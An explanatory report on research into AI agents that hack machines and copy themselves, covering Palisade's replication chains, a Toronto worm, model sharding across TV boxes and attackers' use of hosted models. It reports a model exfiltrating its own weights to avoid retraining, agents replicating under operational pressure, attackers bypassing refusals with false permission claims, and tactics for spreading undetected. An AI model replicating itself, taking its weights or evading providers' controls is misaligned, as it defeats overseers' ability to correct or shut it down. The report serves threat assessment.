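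Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only 8 and produced a working copy in 2. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, took control in 35 of 36 runs and produced a working copy in 29. Better hacking therefore explains almost none of the much-quoted rise from 6% to 81%, at least on this easy target. The newer model was better at moving a large model to an unfamiliar machine and running it.

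Many of the larger Qwen model's runs also failed after the break-in, around the point where it handed the copying over to a second agent. Palisade's researchers attributed most of the late failures to transfers that timed out or agents that ran out of room for text, and they had not tuned the harness for this task. These problems are probably easy to fix.

Palisade also tested whether a copy could make another copy. In the controlled version, the researchers saved each successful copy and restarted it against a new target with a different weakness. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second machine and 6% at the third, not counting refusals. At the third machine, 327 of 421 runs ended in a refusal.

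For a more realistic demonstration, Palisade rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine, then left it alone. It broke into the second machine, installed itself and passed the prompt on, and the copies did the same for the remaining two. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Palisade had set up each machine so that the standard target name led to the next one, and had fitted every machine with a suitable GPU. The demonstration shows that an unattended chain is possible, but one run is not enough to estimate how often such a chain would succeed.

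Most of the successful agents copied the weights directly from the machine they had started on. In fewer runs, the agent worked out, without being prompted to, that the same model was available on Hugging Face, the public model hub, and downloaded it from there.

### The University of Toronto worm

Palisade's agents attacked one named machine at a time. In June 2026, Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto described a worm they had built that had to navigate a network on its own. The network had 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows systems and simulated internet-connected devices. Each machine had at least one planted vulnerability. In each of 15 runs, the researchers released a single agent with no map of the network and let it run for seven days. The agent used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU.

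In an average run, the worm identified the right vulnerability on 31.3 machines, took administrator control of 23.1, and had copies running on 20.4. The copies reached up to seven generations. The paper reports that the worm took over 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of the network's 33 machines is 70%. The higher figure is 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 machines whose vulnerability the worm had identified.

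The worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failure, so the researchers did not rely on its logs alone. They also checked each machine directly for a running copy, and counted a copy only if both the logs and the check confirmed it.

#### How many weak attempts add up

Individual attacks often failed. Over the 15 runs, the agents made 954 attempts and identified the correct vulnerability in 785. They took control in 346, which is 44% of those 785, the success rate the paper reports, and 36% of all attempts. They then copied themselves successfully in 306 cases, so roughly one attempt in three produced a new copy.

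In 66% of the failures that followed a correct identification, the agent chose a suitable approach but wrote faulty code. In another 25%, it could not find the weakness's exact location. Guan and colleagues expect better models to avoid many of these failures.

The worm made up for failed attacks by retrying from other machines. After one agent gave up on a machine, another could attack it later and might take a different route, because a model's output varies. If each attempt had an independent 36% chance of gaining control, at least one of three attempts would succeed 74% of the time, and at least one of five would succeed 89% of the time. The real attempts were less independent because some machines were harder to capture than others. Growth slowed as the easy ones ran out, and about ten machines per run were still uncaptured after a week.

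Several pieces of ordinary software coordinated the copies. An agent reserved a target before attacking it, so that two agents did not waste time on the same machine. Agents also put any passwords they found in a shared store, where copies elsewhere could use them moments later. A machine that had resisted one attack might therefore fall to a later one that used a password found on a different machine.

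#### Borrowed reasoning

Twenty-eight of the 33 machines had no GPU, so the copies on them sent their requests for reasoning to machines that did, switching to another if one was busy or gone. This design lets a worm occupy cheap devices but leaves it dependent on a few expensive ones. If defenders cleaned every infected machine that had a GPU, the copies left on the other machines would be unable to reason.

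The main runs did not really test this dependence. The researchers had only 30 GPUs and wanted to run several copies of the network at once, so they served every agent from a shared pool. The worm could therefore use the model from the start, whether or not it had captured a GPU. In a separate experiment with real GPUs attached, it installed the model, the inference server and a working copy of itself in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The worm has thus spread across a network and installed itself on GPUs in separate experiments, but nobody has observed an outbreak that had to run on GPUs it captured. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that such an outbreak could be slower than the one they measured.

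The worm took about five days to reach half of the network because each target required hundreds of rounds of inference. WannaCry didn't have this delay because its attack was fixed in advance. Defenders would therefore have more time to respond to a worm like this one, though faster hardware and more efficient models would reduce that time.

Patching might help less than it did against WannaCry. The researchers added three machines with vulnerabilities that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. When the agents were given the public advisories, they took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. The model's outdated training data would therefore do little to protect an organisation that takes months to install updates.

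### Are the test environments too soft?

The obvious objection to all these results is that the researchers made the targets easy. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the offensive-security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly points out that Palisade planted the flaws deliberately. He also thinks sending 100 gigabytes through a company network after each break-in would be as conspicuous as "walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain". He accepts that the experiment was probably a first, but notes that malware has been copying itself for decades.

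The table sets out how much help each test gave.

| Test | What the researchers supplied | What the agent installed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Full access to the machine | Its own model and harness | 5 of 10 trials (Llama), 9 of 10 (Qwen) |
| Fudan, 2025 | Login details for a new container | Its own model and harness | 11 of 32 systems succeeded at least once |
| Palisade, 2026 | The target's address, an easy weakness and a suitable GPU | A harness with its own or another model | 0–33% for own weights; up to 81% for another model's |
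| Guan and colleagues, main runs | A network of vulnerable machines, copying tools and shared GPUs | The harness | 306 copies from 954 attempts |
| Guan and colleagues, GPU test | Machines with real GPUs and copying tools | The harness and the model | 68.8% of 32 attempts |

Both 2026 teams concede most of the objection. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Palisade's researchers say their targets lacked the firewalls, limits on repeated requests and intrusion detection that real systems would have. The applications also held login details for the underlying machine, which real ones rarely do, so an attacker would usually need extra steps. Guan and colleagues call the density of vulnerable machines in their network artificial. They describe the network's flat layout, in which every machine could reach every other, as a worst case.

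Palisade's main reply is that its contribution is to test what happens after the break-in, and that other work already tracks hacking ability. The failure data support this. Nearly every frontier model got into the target, and the models differed in whether they could install a working copy. A harder target would have lowered the overall rates without changing that result. But the reply applies only to the copying result, and spread depends on how often agents can break into machines that nobody has prepared for a test.

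The Toronto team concedes that its test network had an unrealistic concentration of vulnerabilities, but argues that each one was realistic because the researchers chose them from public catalogues of flaws and weaknesses that attackers exploit. They think the need for such a vulnerable network reflects the prototype's immaturity, and that the underlying combination of reasoning, copying and stolen computing power would still work without it. They seem right about what is possible, but the concentration greatly affects how fast the worm spreads. If only one machine in ten had a weakness the worm could use, and it spent as long on the others before giving up, it would go from making one new copy every three attempts to about one every thirty.

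The two sides differ most on monitoring. Palisade's researchers agree that a copying agent leaves signs, including large transfers and unusual GPU use, but argue that the agents used varied transfer methods and that large models and new inference servers are routine on the machines such an agent needs. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a figure the researchers cite from the security firm Mandiant.

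That comparison somewhat favors the agent, because the 10-day median covers intrusions in general, and an attacker moving 119 gigabytes (the size of the larger Qwen model) should be easier to notice than one who reads a few files. O'Reilly's china-store remark fits an ordinary office network, where nobody has a reason to send that much data between servers, but it fits an AI company's cluster less well.

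Guan and colleagues deliberately left out concealment to avoid building a better weapon, and their worm left consistent traces that a monitoring system could look for. A criminal's version would probably be harder to detect. Nobody was trying to catch the Toronto worm, so the experiment gives no estimate of how either kind would fare against a working security team.

Palisade's researchers told The Decoder that hardened defences would immediately stop most attempts today, but they did not expect the present barriers to last, because hacking is among the fastest-improving skills of AI agents. The Decoder added that agents could also help defenders find and patch flaws. Outside experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals using agents to automate familiar techniques than about an AI suddenly escaping control. The soft-target objection is only partly reassuring about such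 criminals, because they can choose the softest targets.

### Copying without an order

In the main trials of the Fudan, Palisade and Toronto tests, a person gave the agent a goal that required it to copy itself. These trials measured agents' capability to replicate. There is less evidence about their propensity to replicate on their own initiative, and it is harder to interpret.

Some experiments put an agent under pressure and observe its response. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent must keep a service running while an automated process repeatedly shrinks the service to save resources. In an earlier version, the agent could solve the problem by enlarging the service in place. The new version makes the environment more hostile to test whether the agent deploys a full replica of itself elsewhere.

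Palisade's paper cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the tested models attempted self-replication under such operational pressures. The agents had access to Kubernetes, software that starts and stops copies of a service across a group of machines. Engineers normally use it to start more copies when demand rises. An agent that does the same may be overstepping its permissions without trying to preserve itself, and it would take further tests to tell whether self-preservation was involved.

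Other triggers are more contrived. The same paper reports an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues on Claude 3 Opus. After the researchers trained the model on documents saying it would be retrained to obey harmful requests, it tried to take its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The UK AI Security Institute had found no evidence of spontaneous attempts at self-replication when it published its trends report. For now, the spread of such agents seems more likely to begin with a person releasing one on purpose, which requires only that the agent be able to copy itself.

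### What no test has covered

Palisade's researchers expect the main bottleneck to be finding machines on the open internet that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with a large enough GPU, a step they skipped. Few internet-facing servers currently meet all three conditions. The Toronto worm did search for targets, but in a small network where every machine was vulnerable. In experiments at Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman have tried to make models run on cheap devices, which would reduce the need for large GPUs.

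No test included active defenders. Guan and colleagues say that surviving copies could recapture machines after someone had repaired them, and the design would allow this, but nobody repaired any machines during the seven days. Whether a swarm lasted would depend on how quickly it recovered from repairs and disconnections, which no laboratory test has measured.

Experiments have only partly tested whether agents can pay for their own computing power. RepliBench includes simplified tests of buying computing power and passing identity checks, while the Palisade and Toronto teams had their agents use captured machines, which avoided the need to pay. No agent in these experiments had to earn enough to cover its server bills month after month.

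None of the tests showed a leading closed model escaping with its own weights. Such a model would probably need much larger machines than those in Palisade's chain.

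## Hardware tests: can a swarm run on the devices it infects?

The machines that a swarm could infect most easily are much weaker than the GPU servers in the Palisade and Toronto tests. Off-brand TV boxes, home routers and security cameras usually have 4 gigabytes of memory or less, and a model has to fit in memory to run at a useful speed. In experiments published in October 2026, Zhou and Freeman ran a mid-sized model across a group of TV boxes, but it ran very slowly. In a separate test, a huge model running elsewhere spread a small one across simulated devices. No model has yet both fit on cheap hardware and copied itself from one device to the next.

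### How much memory a model needs

The size of the weights depends on how many parameters the model has and how many bits store each one:

memory in bytes ≈ parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A parameter stored at 4 bits takes half a byte. Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that Anthropic tested, therefore needs about 4.5 gigabytes. Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B needs 13 gigabytes, and GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, needs 372 gigabytes. All three are too big for a device with 4 gigabytes.

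The formula gives a minimum. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes putting the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on a cheap single-board computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The formula gives 500 megabytes at 4 bits, but the file was 768 megabytes. Quantization tools usually keep some of a model's numbers at higher precision, which increases the file size proportionally more for a small model.

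The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. It stores intermediate results for every token to avoid recalculating them. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, stores two lists of 1,024 numbers for each token in each of its 32 layers. At two bytes per number, that is about 128 kilobytes per token, or roughly 1 gigabyte for a text of 8,000 tokens. Agents build up long texts, so they need more of this memory than a chatbot answering a short question.

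Compressing Qwen3.5-9B further, to 2 bits per weight, would shrink it to 2.25 gigabytes. It might then fit on a box with 4 gigabytes of memory, but models usually lose a lot of quality at that level. A device could also leave the weights in flash storage and read them as needed. However, an ordinary model uses all its weights for every token, and reading the 4.5 gigabytes of the 4-bit version at 100 megabytes per second would take 45 seconds, which limits the device to about 80 tokens an hour.

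Models small enough to fit easily on these devices tend to be unreliable. Saxton gave his model three rules and a list of three household devices it could control. It followed the rules and sensibly turned "about a third" into 33, but then switched on a garage light that wasn't on the list. The test lasted one evening, and the task was easy. An agent copying itself to an unfamiliar machine may need hundreds of rounds of inference, and a file or address that the model invents in any of them can make the attempt fail.

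| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Boxes needed if each has 1 GB free | Time to send the weights at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.5 GB (0.77 GB in practice) | 1 | About 10 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.5 GB | 5 | 1 hour |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 13 GB | 13 | 3 hours |
| GLM-5.2 | 372 GB | 372 | 3.4 days |

The number of boxes allows nothing for working memory, so a real swarm would need somewhat more of them.

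### Splitting a model across devices

A model that is too large for one device can run on several, a technique engineers call sharding. Language models consist of layers, and each token passes through the layers in order. One device can hold the first few layers, run them and send the intermediate result to the next device. The last device produces a new token and sends it back to the first, and the process repeats.

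Zhou and Freeman bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each, connected them to a local network and ran Gemma4-26B-A4B across them. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory and held two of the model's layers, according to Infobae's *Gusanos de IA que viven en electrodomésticos* (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, each box's share of the model would take up just under 0.9 gigabytes, which leaves room for Android and the text being processed.

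The choice of model made this easier. The "A4B" in its name means that it uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token. The boxes still need to hold all 26 billion, because the parameters it uses change from token to token, but they do much less calculation than they would for a model that used all 26 billion every time.

Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, which Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* puts at well under one word per second.

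#### What slow links cost

A real botnet would generate text more slowly because its boxes would be in different homes and would have to communicate over the internet. If Anthropic's boxes worked on one text at a time, each token took about 2.6 seconds. A message crosses a local network in roughly a millisecond, so the boxes must have spent nearly all of that time computing. Each token has to cross 15 links, counting the return to the first box. If each crossing took 50 milliseconds over the internet, the crossings would add 0.75 seconds per token and the rate would fall to about 0.30 tokens per second. At 200 milliseconds per crossing, it would fall to 0.18.

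Delays of this size would slow a split model without making it unusable. Delays could be longer when the model reads long inputs. If the intermediate result for each token takes up 6 kilobytes, which is plausible for a model like this, a 10,000-token log file would generate 60 megabytes of traffic on each link. Sending that much takes 48 seconds at an upload speed of 10 megabits per second. Fourteen such links in a row would add about 11 minutes, although the boxes could save some of that time by passing the results on in pieces.

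Boxes also drop out when people unplug them or home connections fail. If each box is available 99% of the time and failures are independent, all 15 are available together 86% of the time. At 95% availability per box, that falls to 46%. A swarm could keep spare boxes ready, but a replacement has to load the missing layers and rebuild those layers' part of the working memory, which is a nuisance on a task that lasts several days.

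#### Would anyone notice the traffic?

TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic's researchers see a trade-off between stealth and speed. Sending several gigabytes to each newly infected device is noticeable, as is unusual traffic between the machines that share a model. Tom's Hardware says such activity would be "very easy to detect".

That seems right for a company network, but less so for a home network. A TV box normally downloads gigabytes of video, and few households monitor what it receives. It is much less normal for one to upload gigabytes to strangers, or to exchange small messages with 14 other homes for days. The household would probably still not notice, so detection would mostly depend on the internet provider.

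### How long the work would take

At 0.39 tokens per second, a group of boxes produces about 33,700 tokens a day. A task that requires the model to write 100,000 tokens therefore takes three days, plus the time the model spends reading.

Setting up a model on a new device is a task of about this size. Anthropic's researchers estimated that a setup would take 28–51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71–150 hours with Gemma4-26B-A4B, according to Tom's Hardware. They based the estimates on the speed of the TV boxes and the number of tokens their agents had used in setup experiments. At 0.39 tokens per second, the Gemma range corresponds to roughly 100,000–210,000 tokens.

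Sending the whole Gemma file over a slow home connection takes only about three hours, so on this hardware the agent's reasoning would take far longer than the copying. Critics of the GPU experiments had focused instead on the time and traffic needed to move weights. A model that reached the answer in fewer tokens would speed up such a swarm, while faster home internet would barely help.

A swarm could save time by recording the commands that worked on one box and running them as a fixed script on identical boxes, using the model only when something unexpected happened. Tom's Hardware considers this kind of hybrid more practical than running the model constantly on every device.

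When a model needs 15 boxes, the swarm's growth rate depends heavily on whether the agent can reuse its setup commands. If it can, and 71 hours is enough to set up a whole new group, the number of copies could double in about three days, provided the swarm found enough boxes. This fits the "doubling time of days" that Zhou and Freeman suggest. If the agent had to reason through the setup separately on every box, a new group would take about 44 days.

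Michael Bailey, the Mirai researcher, told Engadget that sharding is "not full propagation". He has a point, since an infected device that holds two layers of a model can't do anything intelligent by itself. A swarm has to capture about 15 suitable devices to gain one more agent.

### Setting up on unfamiliar hardware

Working out how to install a model on a TV box is harder for an agent than running one that researchers have already installed. Zhou and Freeman tested whether agents could get a model running on nine types of hardware, and Qwen3.5-9B got inference working on eight.

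The test machines included Nvidia's Jetson Nano developer boards, Macs, Xeon servers, a Google TPU (a datacenter chip for AI), AMD's MI300X datacenter GPU and a PC with an RTX 4090 gaming card. These machines need different software, but several are far more powerful than any kitchen device. The result therefore supports the claim that a small model can adapt to different machines more strongly than the claim that it can run on weak ones.

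The researchers then let each copy leave notes for its successor. In the first generation, copies of Qwen successfully set up the model 45% of the time. In later generations, which inherited the notes, the rate was between 61% and 84%, according to Infobae.

Raising the success rate from 45% to 84% would save a slow swarm a lot of time, because an agent would need an average of 1.2 attempts to get one working setup instead of 2.2. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the average time per working setup would fall from 62–113 hours to 33–61 hours.

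The improvement came from notes kept in a text file, with no change to the weights. Bailey told Engadget that an AI botnet would have to retrain its own models to match malware that changes both its signature and its behaviour. Anthropic did not attempt this, and he regards the notes as the closest it came. Notes still seem enough for learning the quirks of a common TV box, and a 50-kilobyte file is much easier to distribute than new weights. Notes would be less useful if the model kept making mistakes that it couldn't recognise.

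### Spreading across a test network

To test the full cycle, Zhou and Freeman set up eight machines in Google's cloud, each running a simulated Android 15 device. They started an agent on one device. The agent had to find another device, transfer files to it, start an inference server there and carry on to the next.

GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. Tom's Hardware reports that no other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 orchestrated it. Zhou and Freeman say that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many individual steps but make mistakes when combining them.

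GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small to hold it, and it installed Llama 3.1 8B on each of them instead of copying itself. The closed models in Palisade's experiment had also installed a model weaker than themselves. The results contain no evidence that Llama 3.1 8B, which dates from 2024, could have kept spreading if someone had switched off the server running GLM-5.2. A swarm of household devices is supposed to avoid having a central server like this one.

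Even Llama 3.1 8B would be too big for a real TV box. Its weights take up 4 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits each, which is all the memory Anthropic's boxes had, and Tom's Hardware calls 4 gigabytes "a relative luxury" for cheap devices like these. A real box would have to run a more heavily compressed copy or a smaller model, or share the work with other boxes.

The agent also had an easy way in, because the researchers had left Android's debug port, which lets developers control a device remotely, open without authentication. They therefore describe the results as an upper bound, and Saxton quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

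Assuming open access is less artificial for off-brand TV boxes than for a company's servers. The boxes typically run a stripped-down version of Android to which manufacturers add no security features, according to Scripps News. Such boxes made up most of the Kimwolf botnet. But a swarm on the internet would have to find the open boxes among many more that were closed, switched off or unreachable. The eight-device test did not include that search, which could be slow at 33,700 tokens a day unless ordinary scanning software did it.

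#### Why advice didn't help

A swarm might get around the weakness of small models by having them query a more capable one. Zhou and Freeman tested this by giving a small model access to Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic frontier model. According to Infobae, the small model did no better, apparently because it couldn't produce the right queries.

Because the small models could work under GLM-5.2's direction, the result suggests that they can carry out instructions but are bad at noticing when a plan has gone wrong, which an agent must do before it can ask a useful question. If so, a swarm of small models might still benefit from a single large model that directed all of them. A harness could also send the larger model regular progress reports, so that the small one wouldn't have to decide when to ask. The failure is therefore weak evidence about what mixed swarms in general could do.

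### What two million boxes would add up to

Kimwolf infected more than two million devices at its peak. With one copy of Gemma4-26B-A4B per group of 15, that many devices could hold about 133,000 copies. At 0.39 tokens per second each, they would produce about 52,000 tokens per second in total. Anthropic's researchers estimate that this equals the output of roughly 40 H100s, which is about 1,300 tokens per second per H100.

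Both numbers are optimistic. The speed comes from boxes on one local network. At the 0.18 tokens per second in the slow-internet example above, the fleet would match fewer than 20 H100s. Many boxes also have less memory than assumed. If each could spare only half a gigabyte, a copy would need at least 26 boxes and the fleet would hold about 77,000 copies.

Tom's Hardware finds the total "not particularly intimidating" because a few servers could do the same work. It also calculates that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 agent-years, even at the fastest estimated setup time of 28 hours per device. But a swarm shares out the work as it grows. With 133,000 agents working at once, it would take about two and a half weeks, though the swarm would have to reach that size first.

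The comparison with 40 H100s is fair for total output, but the botnet can't do all the same work. Forty H100s can run a model like GLM-5.2, while the boxes in this example can run only the much weaker Gemma and take days over each task. The fleet could make many attempts in parallel, such as trying passwords on other devices, but it would be far too slow for an attack in which each step depends on the last and the defenders respond within hours. Ee and colleagues thought that a top-level hacking system might need tens to hundreds of H100s, so a botnet of record size would only just reach the bottom of that range, and its model would be too weak.

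The swarm also wouldn't earn much by selling its computing power. TechRadar mentions that a worm might cover its costs by offering inference through a freelancing service. Even at $1 per million tokens, a high price for a model this small, each group of 15 boxes would earn about 3 cents a day, and the whole fleet about $4,500 a day. But the swarm would have no bills, because the owners of the boxes pay for the electricity and the internet connection.

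Infobae argues that a swarm's persistence on these devices matters more than its limited computing power. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that engineers write patches for phones and computers, but many cheap devices can't be patched, so their owners have to throw them away and buy new ones. A slow swarm could therefore stay on such devices for years if nobody had a reason to replace them.

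Infobae also points out that Anthropic sells closed models and stands to gain if people come to see open weights as dangerous. That is a good reason to read the headline carefully, but the measurements don't make the threat look large. A company that only wanted to frighten people would probably not have published the finding that two million hijacked devices are equivalent to 40 processors.

### More powerful machines

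A swarm that infected gaming PCs would escape most of these limits. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so one card can hold the 13-gigabyte Gemma model that needed 15 TV boxes, with plenty of room left for text. At 50 tokens per second, a reasonable speed for such a card, it would write 100,000 tokens in 33 minutes. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that both of the smaller Qwen models Palisade tested have fewer than 40 billion parameters, the size that the research organisation Epoch AI treats as the limit for a top consumer graphics card. One of them, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself along Palisade's chain of four machines.

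Gaming PCs are a harder target, though. There are far fewer of them than cheap connected devices, their operating systems get regular patches, and they usually sit behind a home router that blocks incoming connections. Owners also turn them off at night, and would probably notice if half the graphics memory became unavailable while they were playing.

Datacenter processors have even more memory. Five H100s together have 400 gigabytes, just enough to hold GLM-5.2 at 4 bits and a modest amount of text. But these processors are scarcer than household devices and more closely monitored. Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial datacenters, as The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) points out.

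The most practical swarm might combine powerful and weak machines, as Guan and colleagues designed their worm to do. One H100 GPU matches the raw output of about 3,300 groups of TV boxes, so a swarm that captured even a few of these GPUs would gain little by running models on the boxes. It could still use the boxes to hide and to get back into the network after losing the GPUs.

Some household devices are also becoming more suitable. According to TechRadar, newer security cameras and video-conferencing equipment with built-in AI chips would be prime targets. These chips speed up calculation but don't add memory, so a camera with 2 gigabytes of memory would still be limited to models of perhaps 2 or 3 billion parameters.

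#### Using a model that is already there

In 2025, the security company Dreadnode tested a way to avoid the delivery problem. Its prototype malware used a small language model already on the victim's computer, so it didn't have to carry a model or contact an outside server for its reasoning. Some newer Windows PCs come with such a model.

Using a built-in model removes the multi-gigabyte transfer and the difficult work of setting up inference, and no model provider can cut the malware off. But the malware can only run on computers that have such a model, and it is limited to the one the manufacturer chose. The prototype worked on a single machine and did not spread. A small built-in model would probably fail at the full replication sequence for the same reasons as the small models in Anthropic's test, so for now this approach seems better suited to a single well-defined task than to a self-operating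 swarm. It will become more useful as manufacturers ship better models.

### How quickly small models are catching up

GLM-5.2 has about 29 times as many parameters as the model that ran on the TV boxes. Cheap devices could run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 if they had more memory or if small models improved enough. Memory improves slowly, partly because people keep TV boxes and routers for years. Small models improve much faster, and a swarm could adopt a new one as soon as somebody published it.

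Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. At the end of that year, the UK AI Security Institute's trends report put the gap at four to eight months. These figures cover open-weight models of any size, including ones like GLM-5.2 that need a server. Epoch estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on one top gaming card trailed the frontier by six to twelve months.

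If the lag is less than a year, today's frontier abilities would reach gaming PCs within a year. But the estimates rest on benchmarks of general ability, and small models may do relatively well on those because a benchmark question usually needs only one good answer. To replicate, a model must get a long series of steps right, and the small models in Anthropic's test failed at this. So small models could lag further behind in replication than in benchmark scores.

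Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2's current level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Tom's Hardware objects that this would not solve the efficiency problem. A 30-billion-parameter model takes up 15 gigabytes at 4 bits regardless of its capability, so a more capable one would still need a group of TV boxes and would run no faster on them. It would save time only by making fewer mistakes and using fewer tokens. To run on a single 4-gigabyte box, a model would have to do the same work with about 5 billion parameters or fewer.

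Better small models would therefore make gaming PCs useful to a swarm well before they made TV boxes useful. A model with around 30 billion parameters that could complete the whole chain would run at full speed on one good graphics card, without sharding.

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that there is "nothing robust so far" to stop an open-weight model from acting as a worm. In work with the safety group FAR.AI, EquiStamp found that a person could remove a model's safeguards with basically any method they could find on Google.

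The problem extends to American models too. Google published the model that ran on the TV boxes, and Meta published the one that GLM-5.2 installed. Infobae stresses that the only open-weight model to complete Anthropic's chain was Chinese, and contrasts this with American labs that keep their weights private. A swarm could use whichever small model was best at the time, so one capable release from any developer would be enough.

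## Case reports on cloud access: how a swarm that rents or steals its model is shut off

Small models can't yet spread across cheap devices unaided, so a swarm's easiest option is to use a more capable model that a company hosts. The company can then cut off the swarm's access. In 2025 and 2026, security companies caught several attackers who relied on other people's models. Cutting off a single account worked well against them, but stolen access made it easier for attackers to start again.

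### What a provider sees and can do

To use a provider's model, someone must open an account, usually with an email address and a payment card, and receives a secret key. The harness attaches this key to every request so the provider knows whom to bill. If a thousand copies of an agent share a key, the provider sees one customer sending requests from a suspicious number of internet addresses.

The requests reveal much more. A language model retains nothing between rounds of inference, so the harness normally sends the agent's instructions, its list of tools and the record of its work with each request. (Some providers store the record themselves.) When an attacker used a hijacked model to run a hacking tool, the tool sent its full instructions each time, so researchers at the security company Sysdig captured every stage of its logic, including how it confirmed a successful break-in.

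A provider can often recognise the harness too. Zenity Labs' *bring your own agent hijacking exposed ai backends to power offensive operations* describes an intruder who connected an agent to a decoy model server in March 2026. The request carried a label identifying its source as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anyone can fake that label, so the researchers generated their own Codex requests and found that the intruder's request had the same structure.

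The mildest and least reliable response is a refusal, either by the model or by a separate filter. IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* reports that the threat-intelligence team Cisco Talos studied attackers' real prompts and found them mostly unsophisticated. Most of the time the attacker claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Nick Biasini of Talos finds it hard to see a solution, because legitimate security testers ask for the same things as criminals.

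Rate limits cap how much an account can use. If an account may send 1,000 requests a minute and each agent sends six, the account can support about 167 agents at full speed. Any additional agents would have to take turns or find another account.

Revoking the key is much more powerful. The provider's servers then reject every request that carries it, so the provider doesn't need to know where the copies are or get permission to enter the machines they run on. If 10,000 copies share one key, all of them lose their model at the next request. The key has to be revoked at the provider, as menow.fr's *Des accès à l’IA volés puis revendus* points out. A company that only replaces a stolen key in its own settings leaves the old one working.

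The provider can also ban the whole account, as Anthropic did with the accounts behind GTG-1002, a Chinese state-linked hacking campaign, in 2025.

| Measure | What it stops | What gets around it | Legitimate users it can hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | One request | A false claim of permission | Security testers |
| Rate limit | Requests above the cap | More accounts | Customers with a sudden rush of work |
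| Key revocation | Every copy that uses the key | Another key | The owner of a stolen key, until they replace it |
| Account ban | Every key on the account | Another account or provider | Customers whom the provider bans by mistake |

### Malware that called a hosted model

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described malware that used a language model while running. One program, PROMPTFLUX, prompted Google's Gemini model every hour to rewrite the program's source code so that security software would not recognise it. According to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*, PROMPTFLUX was experimental and could not yet compromise a device or network. TechCentral.ie's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* reports that Google disabled the assets behind it.

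The Russian state-backed group APT28 used the other program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukrainian targets. The program was disguised as an image generator, and in the background it queried a hosted model for Windows commands that would collect documents and system information. Decipher's *Google* (2025) quotes Google's researchers as calling this their first observation of malware querying a language model "in live operations".

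PROMPTSTEAL got its commands from a model at a well-known company. That source is easy to find and shut off, whereas a malware control server may be in a country that won't cooperate with investigators. However, a request to a popular AI service attracts less attention on an office network than a request to an unknown server.

PROMPTSTEAL used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through Hugging Face's API. Hugging Face could refuse the requests, but Alibaba could not, and APT28 could have responded by running the same weights on its own server. The makers of PROMPTFLUX could not have done this with Gemini, whose weights are not public, so they would have needed a new account or a different model if Google had blocked them.

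Neither program was a swarm, and people chose the targets. Google has since found a case closer to the "remote brain" that Ee and colleagues describe. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes an intruder who installed a backdoor. The backdoor sent its instructions to a remote model to reason through, then executed commands locally.

### Personality replicators

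One Austrian developer built OpenClaw, an agent that UNU Campus Computing Centre's *the lobster in the machine* says reached millions of ordinary machines. It is a natural basis for personality replicators because only about 50 kilobytes of text distinguish one agent from another. *Personality self-replicators* says the technical steps of copying are well within current models' ability. It also notes that some hosting companies offer free tiers, so a copy might not have to pay for its server at first.

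The agent can duplicate everything except its access to the model. It could, at no extra cost, give each copy the key it already uses, but then revoking that one key would stop every copy. Or it could obtain a separate key for each copy, but then every copy would need its own account and a way to pay.

Hosting and payment companies could also cut the agent off. The essay adds that defenders might find a security flaw in the agent's software and use it to disable many copies, although developers are also patching such flaws quickly. For any of this to happen, somebody must first notice the agent. From outside, a well-behaved replicator looks like any other web application that calls a language model. If hosts looked for servers that make frequent calls to model providers, as the essay suggests, they would find a great many innocent ones.

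Hosts would have even less control if agents could rent space on a decentralised network. A project called Moltbunker claims to offer this. According to the essay, it is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but a working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year. An agent that moved its files to such a network but still called Claude or GPT could lose access if the model's provider revoked it.

Weight-based replicators are harder to shut down because they have no shared key to cancel, so defenders have to find the machines that hold the weights one by one. *Personality self-replicators* predicts that personality replicators will appear before weight-based ones and do less harm.

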